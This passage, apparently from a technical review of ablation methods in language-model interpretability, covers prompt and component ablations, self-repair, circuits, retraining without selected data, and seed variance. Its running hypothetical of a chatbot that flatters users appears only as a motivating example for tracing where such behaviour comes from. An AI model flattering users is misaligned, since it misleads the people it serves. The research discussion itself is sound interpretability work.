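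A standard method that scores words singly attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", but Butler and colleagues report that changing the word to "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. SPEX identified a group of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the error almost disappeared. This last test is better evidence than the SPEX weights because the synonyms left the story's meaning and grammar intact, so neither missing information nor a garbled prompt can explain the change.

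### When the missing words make little difference

Many prompt ablations have the opposite result, and the model still answers correctly after the researcher removes words that seem essential. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis studied this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) by deleting whole classes of words, such as all the nouns, from standard test questions. They tested eight large language models and several encoders, an older type of language model that classifies text instead of writing it.

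Their main task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. To compare models of different ability, they calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (original score − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33 percent, so a model that falls from 90 to 60 percent has kept a little under half of its advantage over chance. On MNLI, a widely used collection of such questions, the models that answered without first writing out their reasoning kept between 36 and 72 percent of their advantage when every noun was removed. On ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool language models, they kept only 14 to 29 percent. Model size made little difference. One model that did reason first, Grok 4.7, kept similar shares on both, though the researchers gave it fewer questions.

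Deleting nouns also led several models to give the same answer to nearly every question, which is easy to mistake for lost information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 87 percent of the MNLI questions, up from 52 percent on the intact text. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept just 22 percent of its advantage. The figure was 49 percent after the researchers subtracted each answer's average score, which removes a constant preference. A researcher who looked only at raw accuracy would therefore have overestimated the importance of nouns.

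An earlier way of dealing with odd inputs was to train a model on them. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed "remove and retrain" as a test for methods that claim to identify the important pixels in a picture. They replaced the supposedly important pixels with a uniform colour in both the training and test images, trained a new classifier on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the new classifier had been trained on images with blank patches, a fall in accuracy could no longer be attributed to unfamiliar inputs. Many popular methods were no better than choosing pixels at random. When the researchers blanked out 90 percent of the pixels at random, a classifier trained on the resulting images still recognised about 64 percent of the images in a standard collection, compared with 77 percent for intact pictures.

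Retraining solves one problem, but the experiment then describes a different model. The original classifier may have relied heavily on pixels that the retrained one learned to do without. Remove and retrain therefore measures how much useful information is left in the pictures, not what the original model was using. Retraining is also impractical for a large language model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to imitate it without training by putting five examples without nouns, along with their answers, into the prompt, but this did not help.

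The models may have done so well on MNLI without nouns because the questions were in their training data and they recognised them even with words missing, or because the questions contained giveaways. The people who wrote MNLI's contradictions often used words like "not" and "never", which remain when nouns are deleted. To separate the two explanations, the researchers made 368 new questions from recent text that none of the models could have been trained on. Some imitated MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known giveaways. With nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the imitation questions than on the others. When the researchers instead deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never", all seven models they tested did better on the questions that avoided the giveaways. Memorisation does not easily explain this reversal, which suggests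 that giveaways were the main reason the models did well without nouns.

A third explanation is that the models had already learned much of the answer. This is most likely why they kept 64 to 89 percent of their advantage on a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedicine when given no evidence passage.

A fourth possibility is that the model infers the missing words. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small models on undamaged number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then tested whether they could continue sequences with some of the numbers overwritten. One model still gave the right continuation about half the time with 40 percent of the sequence damaged. After some training on damaged sequences, it did equally well with 90 percent damaged.

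The researchers also copied the model's intermediate results from a run on the intact sequence into a run on the damaged one, position by position. In the first layer, copying at a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as copying at an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, copying at intact positions had more effect, and near the last layer almost all the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. This is consistent with useful information moving out of the damaged positions early on, but it doesn't prove that the model reconstructs the missing numbers. Garg and Beck found a similar pattern in language models with up to 32 billion parameters, though background knowledge may also have helped those models.

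If deleting a sentence from a prompt does not change a model's output, the model may have ignored the sentence. It may also have found the same information in another part of the prompt, learned it in training, or inferred it from the remaining text. In these other cases, the model may still use the sentence when it is present.

### Four replacements for a component

At each token, a language model keeps a running total of its intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers. This total is called the residual stream. The two main kinds of component, attention heads and MLP blocks, each add their output to it. An MLP block processes the information at one token without using information from other tokens. Because the components only add to the total, a researcher can ablate one by changing what it adds and letting the rest of the calculation proceed.

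Let A(x) be the component's normal output on prompt x, and let M(x) be the model's normal output. M_A(x, a) is the model's output when the researcher replaces A(x) with a. The effect of the ablation is the average distance between the two outputs:

Δ = E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

E is the average over prompts X from some task, and L is the researcher's chosen measure of distance. There are four common rules for choosing a.

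- Zero ablation: a = 0
- Mean ablation: a = E[A(X′)], the component's average output over the task's prompts
- Resample ablation: a = A(X′), its output on another prompt X′ drawn at random
- Optimal ablation: a = a*, the constant that makes Δ as small as possible

These can give very different results. Suppose a head does nothing except add points directly to the score of the right answer. On nine prompts out of ten it adds 9 points, and on the tenth it adds 19, so its average is 10. Let L be the size of the change in the score.

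| Rule | Replacement | Change on the nine prompts | Change on the tenth | Average change Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Resample | 9 or 19, at random | 0 or 10 | 0 or 10 | 1.8 |
| Optimal | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Zero ablation puts the head's contribution at 10 points, and mean ablation puts it at less than 2. Both figures are correct, but they differ because most of what the head adds is the same on every prompt and could be replaced by a constant. Zero ablation counts this constant part as the head's contribution, while mean ablation doesn't. Mean ablation is therefore the better measure of what the head adds in response to a particular prompt, but a researcher who wants to delete the head without replacing it should use zero ablation.

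In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) found the same disagreement in a real model. They tried to reduce GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, to the parts it needs to complete three-letter acronyms. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by at most 20 percent before its accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, which left a fixed value in place of each discarded head, they could remove all but two of the heads and still get every test acronym right. On this task, the model needed only a constant output from the other heads, whatever the prompt.

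*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces optimal ablation and distinguishes two ways in which replacing a component can do harm. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components need. "Spoofing" inserts false information, so that the model treats the prompt as if it were a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training. Someone measuring a component's importance wants to see the effect of deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

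Their argument for the optimal constant is that all four rules delete the same information, because none of the replacements carries information about the prompt at hand. Any extra damage from one rule must therefore come from the replacement itself. The rule that does the least damage is the closest to pure deletion, though its damage estimate may still be too high, because even the best constant can disrupt later layers somewhat.

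Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the park, and Anna gave a ball to", which the model should finish with "Ben". For a typical component, optimal ablation had 11 percent of the effect of zero ablation, 18 percent of that of resampling, and 33 percent of that of mean ablation. Nearly nine-tenths of the effect measured with zero ablation was therefore spoofing. The best constant has no formula, so they started at the mean and adjusted it step by step.

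Other researchers avoid constants altogether. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of locating the parts of a model that do a task, takes each replacement from a run on a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with other names. The component then has only outputs that it would really produce. This is a reasonable precaution, but someone has to design the matched prompts, and their design partly determines what the experiment tests. Swapping Anna and Ben tests how the model chooses between the two, while replacing one of them with a random name tests how it distinguishes the right name from an unrelated one. Good pairs are also much harder to write for a loose behaviour like flattery than for a sentence with two names. On the ball-giving sentences, where pairs are easy to write, optimal ablation ranked the components in nearly the same order as matched prompts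 did (a correlation of 0.91), while the correlation for zero ablation was only 0.59.

### Does a circuit belong to its task?

Researchers often ablate components to find a circuit, a small set of components that perform some task together. The usual evidence for a circuit is that the model does worse at the task without those components, but removing enough of a model will make it worse at almost any task.

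Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) show in *Thinking Sparks!* how confusing the results can be. They looked for heads that had become active when developers trained models to reason at length, and zeroed between five and ten of them. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 30 to 26.6 percent, which is consistent with these being reasoning heads. But zeroing heads associated with trivia questions reduced the same model's score to 0 on all four tests they used, which suggests that this broke the model rather than removing a particular skill. In a model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the competition score from 40 to 53.3 percent, and zeroing the trivia heads raised it to 50. The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop from 30 to 26.6 percent amounts to one problem and the rise from 40 to 53.3 percent to four.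 With so few problems, and some randomness in how the models write their answers, luck could account for much of these changes.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this more systematically on six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated the importance of every component and selected the top 10 percent. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They then compared the loss of accuracy from zeroing the circuit with that from zeroing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. On most tasks, zeroing the circuit reduced accuracy more. The important components were also consistent across examples. In the median case, 89 percent of the components selected for a single example belonged to the task's circuit.

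Then they zeroed the circuits of other tasks. If a circuit is specific to addition, say, removing it should harm addition more than removing the circuit for science questions does. This is the logic of Teuber's double dissociation. For whole heads and blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits overlapped heavily, and in one model 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared were MLP blocks. Perhaps these blocks do general work that every task needs, in which case removing them would harm every task and wouldn't show which components are specific to one.

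The researchers repeated the experiment with individual neurons, the thousands of small units inside each MLP block. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance by 29 points more than removing another task's, so these circuits were specific to their tasks. But they were not consistent across examples, since only about 4 percent of the neurons that were important for one example belonged to the task's circuit. The larger components had shown the opposite pattern, recurring across examples without distinguishing between tasks. Whether bigger models avoid this trade-off is an open question.

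These results probably don't depend on the replacement rule. The accuracy losses from removing whole components under mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 with those under zero ablation. The rule seems to matter more for the importance of a single head than for the effect of removing a large set. The method of estimating importance mattered far more. Two standard methods applied to the same task produced circuits that shared only 23 percent of their combined components, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced circuits that shared 56 percent. Because changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did, it is hard to speak of a single circuit for a task.

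### Self-repair

As with gene knockouts, a component whose removal changes nothing may still matter, because later parts of the network can make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

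Unlike Goltz's animals, which took time to recover, a network can compensate for a removed part within a single run, because the later components receive a different input and so produce a different output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads. A head can raise the score of the correct next token in two ways: by adding to it directly, or by supplying information that later components use. The direct part can be calculated without any ablation. If nothing later in the network reacted to the head's removal, the score would fall by exactly that amount. So they define

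self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but the score falls by only 0.2 when a researcher replaces the head's output with something unrelated. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the network made up for three-fifths of the expected loss.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, on ordinary text of the kind the models had trained on, and traced it to two mechanisms. The less obvious one is a rescaling step. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size to keep the numbers manageable. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining values end up larger. Suppose removing a head would lower the correct token's score from 15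 to 14.5. If the smaller divisor makes every score 2 percent larger, the result is 14.79. The loss is about 0.2, as in the example above, although no other component has taken over the head's function. On average, in many layers, this rescaling made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

In the other mechanism, neurons normally cancel part of what an earlier component has added. If a head adds 1 point to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net gain is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3, not by 1. A few neurons often did much of the cancelling, but which neurons did so varied from prompt to prompt.

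The rescaling suggests that at least some of this repair is not a safety mechanism, although Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed the repair had a purpose. They also consider another explanation, in which the current total is a rough guess at the next token and each layer adjusts it to make it more accurate. If an early head fails to make an adjustment, a later head that is able to make it can still do so. This fits the discovery of "backup" heads, which take over when the usual ones are missing. However, some basic kinds of head don't seem to have any backup, which is evidence against this explanation.

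Self-repair makes a null result ambiguous, and more data won't resolve the ambiguity. Removing a head with a large direct effect may leave the score unchanged, and it isn't clear whether such a head should be called important. The amount of repair also varies widely between tokens, and sometimes the model overcompensates and does better without the head. But repair is usually partial, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out, which leaves only the borderline cases in doubt.

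An experimenter has some ways to guard against these problems. She can calculate the head's direct effect as well as ablating it, and be suspicious if the two results differ. She can hold the final division at its original value, which removes the rescaling. She can avoid zero ablation, which tends to disturb the size of the residual stream the most. She can also ablate the head together with its suspected backups, for the same reason that someone testing the two Curie documents has to remove both.

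### From use to origin

Even with these precautions, ablating a prompt or a component shows only what a finished model uses, not how it came to use it. Kang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini got the altered trolley problem wrong because it was too closely fitted to the original version. That is quite plausible, but the synonym test shows only that four words together trigger the wrong answer. The tendency might have come from philosophy pages in the pretraining data, or from post-training examples in which the approved answer to a moral puzzle was to save the five. Finding the heads that respond to the four words would not identify the source either, since many different bodies of text could have produced the same heads.

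Searching the training data is of limited help. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public corpus closely related to the one used to train two of their models, and found no sign that questions whose source text appeared there were more robust to deletions. But this compares different questions put to the same model, so it doesn't show how the model would have answered if it had been trained without the text. To find out whether GPT-4o mini learned its mistake from the classic trolley problem, someone would have to remove the problem from the training data and retrain the model.

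## Removing training data and retraining: how the experiment is set up

The cleanest data ablations so far concern English grammar, because linguists already have tests for it and software can find nearly every sentence in a corpus that contains a given construction. Software can't do this for flattery or bad reasoning about trolley problems, but the procedure is much the same for any behaviour. The researcher names the behaviour and a test for it, finds and removes the relevant training data, and trains a new model along with some controls. She then compares the models on test items she didn't use to choose the data. Her choices at each step affect what the result means.

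### Choosing the test

Grammar studies mostly use minimal pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The two sentences differ by a word or so, and only one is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. The usual source is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each.

Even with a test this simple, the scoring method can change the result. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without four constructions. One was the use of words like "anymore", which normally need a negation or something similar nearby: "I'm not playing anymore" is fine, but "I'm playing anymore" is not. In their largest run, removing such sentences from the training data lowered accuracy from 86 to 54 percent when they compared the total probability of each sentence.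 Total probability favours short sentences, and the grammatical sentence is often longer because it contains "not". When they compared the average per token instead, accuracy fell only from 99 to 91 percent.

The same two models therefore show an effect of 32 points or 8 points, depending on the scoring rule. Averaging is also biased, because it depends on how the model splits words into tokens, so neither figure is clearly the right one. A researcher who picks the scoring rule after seeing both results can largely choose her conclusion.

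### Defining the data and finding it

Sentences that contain the construction are called direct evidence, and they are the obvious ones to remove. Sentences that lack it but may still help a model to learn it are indirect evidence. Researchers differ on where to divide the two. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) removed some constructions completely, but others only where they occurred with words from BLiMP's test sentences. For instance, "those products" stayed in the corpus because "products" is not one of BLiMP's nouns. Passing the test after this narrower filtering shows only that a model can apply a familiar rule to new words.

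Patil and colleagues found the sentences to remove with a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word. Their 15 filters removed between about 0.01 and 18.5 percent of the sentences in a Wikipedia corpus, and in doubtful cases they preferred to remove too much. This suited their question of whether a model can learn a construction it has never seen. If a model trained on the filtered corpus does well, the main worry is that the filter missed some examples, while a poor result may mean that the filter removed something else the model needed.

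Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, checked whether examples missed by their search mattered. They studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural noun. Their search pattern detected 2,448 of these among 11.5 million utterances, and in a final check by hand it caught 17 out of 18. To test the effect of a few hundred missed phrases, they replaced 300 of the phrases with scrambled versions, such as "a five beautiful days". If 300 examples were enough to teach a construction, the model should have learned the scrambled order too. The test did not change their conclusions.

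No parser can identify a behaviour like flattery, so a researcher would have to find examples with keywords or a classifier. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) used a language model to classify how excerpts from training corpora express common associations, such as that aeroplanes are fast. Its labels agreed with human judgement 83 percent of the time. That is probably good enough to estimate how common each kind of text is, but a removal filter with a similar error rate could leave many examples behind.

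Researchers can also rank all the training data by its estimated influence on the behaviour and remove the highest-ranked examples. This can turn up sentences that nobody would have thought to search for, but the researchers then have to work out what those sentences have in common.

### Whether to refill the corpus

Taking sentences out leaves a smaller corpus, and a model trained on less text may do worse for that reason alone. Misra and Mahowald repeated other sentences to keep the number of training tokens the same. Patil and colleagues cut every corpus, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million lines. The number of tokens still varied by up to 4.2 percent, because some filters removed mostly long sentences. In most of the experiments in *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added text to a training run and took out an equal amount of the original data to make room for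 it.

Refilling the training set with other text means that the experiment tests the effect of the added text as well as the removal. This hardly matters when 2,448 phrases are removed from 11.5 million utterances, but it could matter a good deal when a filter removes 18.5 percent of the sentences.

Refilling the dataset doesn't restore the old proportions either. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (2026) reports no consistent effect of removing direct evidence, and side effects of the filters may be part of the reason. One filter removed so many ordinary questions that questions containing "wanna" became a larger share of those that remained, which may have made the "wanna" questions easier to learn. In another case, models got better at forming questions after the researchers removed the direct evidence for how to form them. The researchers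 suspect this happened because the removed sentences were more complex than average, so the remaining text was easier to learn from.

### Retraining and control arms

Ideally, the new model differs from the old one only in its training data. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues gave each new model the same starting weights as the original and the same sentences in the same order, except the removed ones. Sindlinger and colleagues also used the same starting weights, but they shuffled the data separately for each model and trained only one model per condition, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance. Patil and colleagues trained five models with different seeds on each corpus and compared the averages. This estimates the average effect across seeds, whereas Dai and colleagues' paired runs show the effect with the seed held fixed.

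The experiment needs a matched random control, an arm from which the researcher removes an equal amount of similar but randomly chosen data. Comparing the main arm with the original model alone can't show whether an effect came from losing these particular sentences or from losing any sentences at all. The researcher must define "similar", because long sentences full of unusual words may teach a model more than short, plain ones. If the control loses as much accuracy as the main arm, the data removed in the main arm had no special importance for the behaviour. Further arms can test other explanations, such as that the removed sentences mattered only because they shared vocabulary with the test.

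The last step is to measure the effect on held-out items. An influence ranking uses test items to choose which data to remove, so a loss of accuracy on those same items might only show that the model had relied on certain sentences for certain questions. It also helps to test other behaviours, to see whether the removal affected more than the one being studied, just as it mattered whether Flourens's unsteady pigeon could still see.

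Removing data can even improve some answers, though an average may not show this. Sindlinger and colleagues started with 3,221 facts that had enough support in Wikipedia. For each fact their model had learned, they deleted every sentence that named both parts, such as Warsaw and Poland, and often sentences that named only one. After retraining, the share of facts the model got right fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. But it had lost 261 facts, or 8 percent of the set, and gained others that the original model got wrong. For example, with "Warsaw" gone from the training data, the model could correctly answer "Prague" when asked for the Czech capital.

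### An experiment on 15 constructions

Dai and colleagues' study has nearly all of these features. They trained five reference models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their starting weights. For each of the 15 grammatical phenomena that Patil and colleagues had studied, the researchers split the test pairs into two groups, one for choosing which data to remove and one for measuring the effect of removing it.

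For each phenomenon and reference model, they estimated how much every training sentence supported the model's preference for the grammatical member of a pair. They used Patil and colleagues' filters to set aside the direct evidence, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They did not replace the removed sentences. They trained each new model for as many passes through its data as the reference model had made when it performed best.

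They compared this with three other removals of the same size:

- **Matched random:** for each sentence in the influential group, another sentence of the same length and with similarly common words
- **Word overlap:** the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs, according to BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results
- **Direct evidence:** a random 60,000 of the sentences that contained the construction, which was possible for only five phenomena because the others had too few

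The first two groups, like the influential sentences, contained no direct evidence as far as the filters could tell.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five reference models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to the phenomenon whose evidence was removed. Compared with the reference models, removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing the evidence for a different phenomenon lowered it by a median of 0.3. The largest losses across phenomena were between closely related ones. Agreement in "this book" and agreement in "this gray book" each lost about 8 points when the researchers removed the other's evidence.

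Removing sentences with similar vocabulary had little effect. For 14 of the 15 phenomena, it did at most 1.7 points more damage than removing random sentences, and sometimes less. Shared words therefore don't explain why the influential sentences mattered. Shared structure is a better candidate explanation, because the influential sentences met some of the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for a test pair about "patients who can sell some couch" not investigating "themselves". It has a subject and a matching reflexive pronoun, but lacks the relative clause that would have made it direct evidence.

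The largest effects are harder to interpret. In the five phenomena with the biggest extra losses, the retrained models ended below 50 percent. On sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", accuracy fell from 55 to 6 percent. A model that had only lost its knowledge of the construction would score about 50 percent, but these models chose the wrong sentence more often than the right one. Removing the data may have shifted a broader preference that BLiMP's formulaic test sentences pick up, a possibility Dai and colleagues raise for constructions the models had barely learned. For the other ten phenomena, the extra loss was between 3.2 and 17.4 points, which is still substantial for removing 2.5 percent of the corpus.

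### Why removing the obvious examples often did less

Dai and colleagues looked for indirect evidence because earlier studies had shown that it must exist. When Patil and colleagues filtered out direct evidence, their models' scores fell surprisingly little. They trained 160 models, half of them transformers (the design behind today's language models) and half an older type. The transformers lost an average of 4.6 points on the tests that each filter targeted, though some losses were much larger, including 29 points on pairs like "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain".

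The average effect is small partly because it was measured by accuracy. On pairs like "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue" and "Ann thinks that herself looks like Sue", models scored 100 percent with or without the direct evidence, but removing it reduced the typical gap between the two sentences' log-probabilities from about 8 to less than 5. The models' preference for the correct sentence weakened, but not enough to change their answers.

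Misra and Mahowald found a larger effect, but their models also learned a great deal without direct evidence. A model got an item right only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four garbled versions, so guessing would score about 6 percent. Removing every detected phrase like "a beautiful five days" from the training data lowered accuracy from 70 to 47 percent. Misra and Mahowald also trained models on a corpus in which scrambled phrases like "five beautiful a days" replaced the normal ones. These models scored 43 percent on the normal order, which they had never seen, and 37 percent on the scrambled order, which seems to have been harder to learn even from examples.

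The models must have been learning the normal order from something else. Misra and Mahowald guessed that it was sentences like "a few days is all we need", in which a plural noun phrase also behaves as a singular. When they removed these sentences as well, the probability the models assigned to new examples of the construction fell by 36.5 percent on average. Removing the same amount of other text had much less effect.

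Dai and colleagues could compare direct and indirect evidence for five phenomena. The table gives accuracy after each removal, in percent.

| Example of the construction | Share of direct evidence removed | Random removed | Direct removed | Indirect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | 13 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| "This goose isn't bothering Edward" | 21 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
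| "No man has revealed more than 5 forks" | 34 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 40.1 |
| "Most cashiers are disliked" | 57 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" | 87 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 64.2 |

Removing direct evidence reduced accuracy less than removing indirect evidence in every row. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers removed the most influential indirect sentences but chose the direct ones at random, and left between 13 and 87 percent of the direct evidence in place. The more direct evidence they removed, the more accuracy the models lost compared with the random removal, from 0.1 points in the first row to 7.4 in the last. Five phenomena are too few to prove much, but one would expect this pattern from redundancy. As with the two documents about Marie Curie's birthplace, removing some examples does little while others remain.

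But redundancy can't be the whole explanation. In the last row, removing nearly all the direct evidence still did less damage than removing indirect evidence.

Direct evidence was more likely than other text to rank as influential. Sentences like "There are many people here" made up about 1 percent of the corpus, but 90 percent of the 100 most influential sentences for their phenomenon and 15 percent of the top 60,000. However, an ordinary corpus contains far more sentences that resemble a construction than sentences that contain it. Across the 15 phenomena, direct evidence made up a median of only 5.7 percent of the top 60,000. The filters were narrow, so they counted some direct examples as indirect, such as "those products". Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many others the filters had missed.

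Removing only the documents that mention a behaviour can miss the documents that taught it. Suppose a developer deletes every page containing the word "flattery", retrains her chatbot, and finds that it flatters people almost as much as before. She can't rule out the training data as the cause, because the chatbot could have learned from gushing product reviews or polite replies to bad poems, which seldom use the word. Many of the deleted pages probably criticised flattery, so removing them might have made the behaviour worse. Her result would show only that those pages were not necessary for the behaviour, given everything else in the corpus.

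### From small models to large ones

These designs are feasible because the models are tiny by current standards. Dai and colleagues trained 275 of them, typically in about 23 hours each on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), for a total of about 5,700 GPU-hours. They say they could not have afforded the same validation at a larger scale. Bordt and Pawelczyk similarly say that, across the field, what a single project can hope to learn often doesn't justify the cost of training a general-purpose model from scratch.

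It is unclear whether large models can also learn a construction without direct examples. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, using a larger model for the largest amounts, and found that direct examples generally became more important as the amount of data grew. With 68 million tokens, removing sentences with reflexives such as "himself" did not lower accuracy, which was 58 percent for the original model and 62 percent for the filtered one. With 1.3 billion tokens, removal cut accuracy from 75 to 31 percent, and with 5.6 billion from 75 to 50. With these two larger amounts, removal brought accuracy on three of the four constructions to roughly chance or below.

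A small effect in a small model may reflect the model more than the data, because a model that has barely learned a construction has little performance to lose. The studies also used different filters. Patil and colleagues removed reflexives only in particular contexts and left many other sentences with "himself" in the corpus, while Sindlinger and colleagues tried to remove the phenomenon as a whole. Sentences like "There are few cars" were an exception to the trend. Their loss in performance shrank from 23 points with the least training data to 7 with the most, possibly because the filter missed some examples.

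The kind of data that helps a model may also change with the model's size. Mun and colleagues compared published models with 14 million to 32 billion parameters. They found that larger models learned an association better when its two terms often appeared together in the training data, but smaller models did not. This is only a correlation. For causal evidence, they trained models with 68 million parameters on simple stories about invented categories, but models that small might not show an effect that appears only in larger ones.

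None of the models in these removal experiments went through post-training. To find out where a finished chatbot's flattery came from, a developer would also have to post-train every model in the comparison, and a difference that was clear after pretraining might grow, shrink or disappear during post-training.

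## Telling a real effect from chance and from side effects

A model retrained without certain documents will usually differ from the original even if it learned nothing from them, because two training runs rarely produce the same model. Filtering a corpus also tends to change more than the experimenter intended. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 30 percent of test conversations, and a version trained without the suspect forum posts does so in 27 percent. The posts may have caused the difference, but so may chance or another change introduced by the filtering.

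### Same data, different models

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many thousands of small steps, and each step depends on the earlier ones, so small early differences can grow. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single parameter was enough to send the two networks to different solutions, but the same change had much less effect later.

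Retraining a model with its original seed after removing some text doesn't hold everything else constant. Removing even one sentence from the corpus changes at least one training step, and if that step comes early, the retrained model may diverge from the original for reasons unrelated to the sentence's content.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the starting parameters and the data order separately, with five 300-million-parameter models trained each way. The standard deviation of the loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Five models give a rough estimate, but either source of randomness alone seems to produce nearly the full spread, so controlling just one reduces it only slightly.

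Models with the same average score can still give different answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten largest models were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training. If one of them had been the only model trained without the forum posts, its unusual results would have looked like an effect of removing the posts.

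Sometimes the outcomes form two separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of a small language model to random values and continued training it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of questions. When questions made up 5 percent of the data, most models scored close to zero because they had not learned the answer format. At 10 percent, some models still scored near zero, while others scored at least the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Above 20 percent, all 80 models learned the format.

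Reducing the share of questions to 10 percent mainly changed how often training succeeded, so an experimenter who trained only one model per condition could have seen a large effect or none.

### What ordinary error bars leave out

The error bar in a paper often comes from testing one finished model. *Projected Distillation* (2026) distinguishes a training seed, which produces a new model, from an evaluation seed, which produces new answers from the same model. On its larger tests, scores typically varied by about 0.6 percentage points between evaluation seeds. The same model would probably get a similar score if tested again, but this result doesn't show how a newly trained model would score.

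Late in a project to make language models reason in Greek, described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) retrained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model with new seeds. They had already spent weeks interpreting differences between training datasets. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and it undermined five conclusions they had already written down. The uncertainty from using only 1,000 test questions was about ±3.4 points.

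Error bars over test questions miss this because they treat each question as a separate draw. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that this is reasonable for randomness in a model's answers but not for training seeds, which can change many answers together. In the Greek project, changing one seed reduced a model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, while its results on the other two kinds of statement did not change. The model had switched from answering "true" to "unknown". Adding more questions would have measured this tendency more precisely but would not have shown how often training produces it.

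Image generators have the same problem. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compared 25 training runs of one generator and found that retraining changed a standard quality score 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same model. Generating more images from one model reduces only the smaller source of variation.

On small or noisy tests, though, most of the apparent variation between training runs can come from the testing. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across repeated tests of the same models, with the largest on mathematics tests of 30 or 40 questions. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines why different problems seemed hard for models trained with different seeds. Retesting a single model reproduced about 81 percent of the difference. Experimenters should therefore train several models and test each one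 several times, or they may attribute noise in the test to the training.

### How much scores vary between seeds

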